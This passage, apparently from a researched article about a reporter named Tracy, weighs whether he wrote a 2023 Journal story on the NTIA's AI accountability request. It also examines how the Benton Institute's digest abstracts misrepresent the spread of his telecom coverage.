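The same doubt applies to a Journal story from 11 April 2023, the day the NTIA asked for public comment on how to make AI systems accountable. The agency sought views on measures to assure outsiders that a system was legal, effective, ethical and safe, and highlighted proposals for compulsory audits and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Department of Commerce’s NTIA Sets Sights on Developing Federal AI Accountability Policies* (2023). Windows Central's *AI regulations in the making?* credited the Journal with reporting the news first but named no reporter.

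Tracy is a likely author of both articles, since this was his beat. Benton's listings don't name him, but that is no evidence against it, because Benton usually gives only the newspaper's name when it links to a Journal article without summarizing it. The Benton Institute's *Daily Digest 4/13/2023 (Alicia Cobb Shepard)* (2023) does this several times. For the accountability request, the Benton Institute's *Daily Digest 4/12/2023* (2023) linked to the NTIA's own announcement.

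### How Benton's choices shape the record

Benton picks articles for readers who care about universal broadband, so its abstracts probably overstate how much of Tracy's time went to the subject. Ten of the 19 abstracts are about extending broadband or making it affordable, but broadband subsidies are just one of eight subjects named in the layoff notice. Two of the others, robocalls and the technology industry's lobbying, don't appear in the abstracts, and neither does AI. The notice doesn't show how many articles he wrote on each subject, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

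The abstracts are also very short, some only a sentence or two, and they rarely show whom Tracy interviewed or what documents he obtained. Benton warns readers of its digest that the summaries' "sometimes informal tone" may not match the original articles, so the summaries are a poor guide to Tracy's prose.
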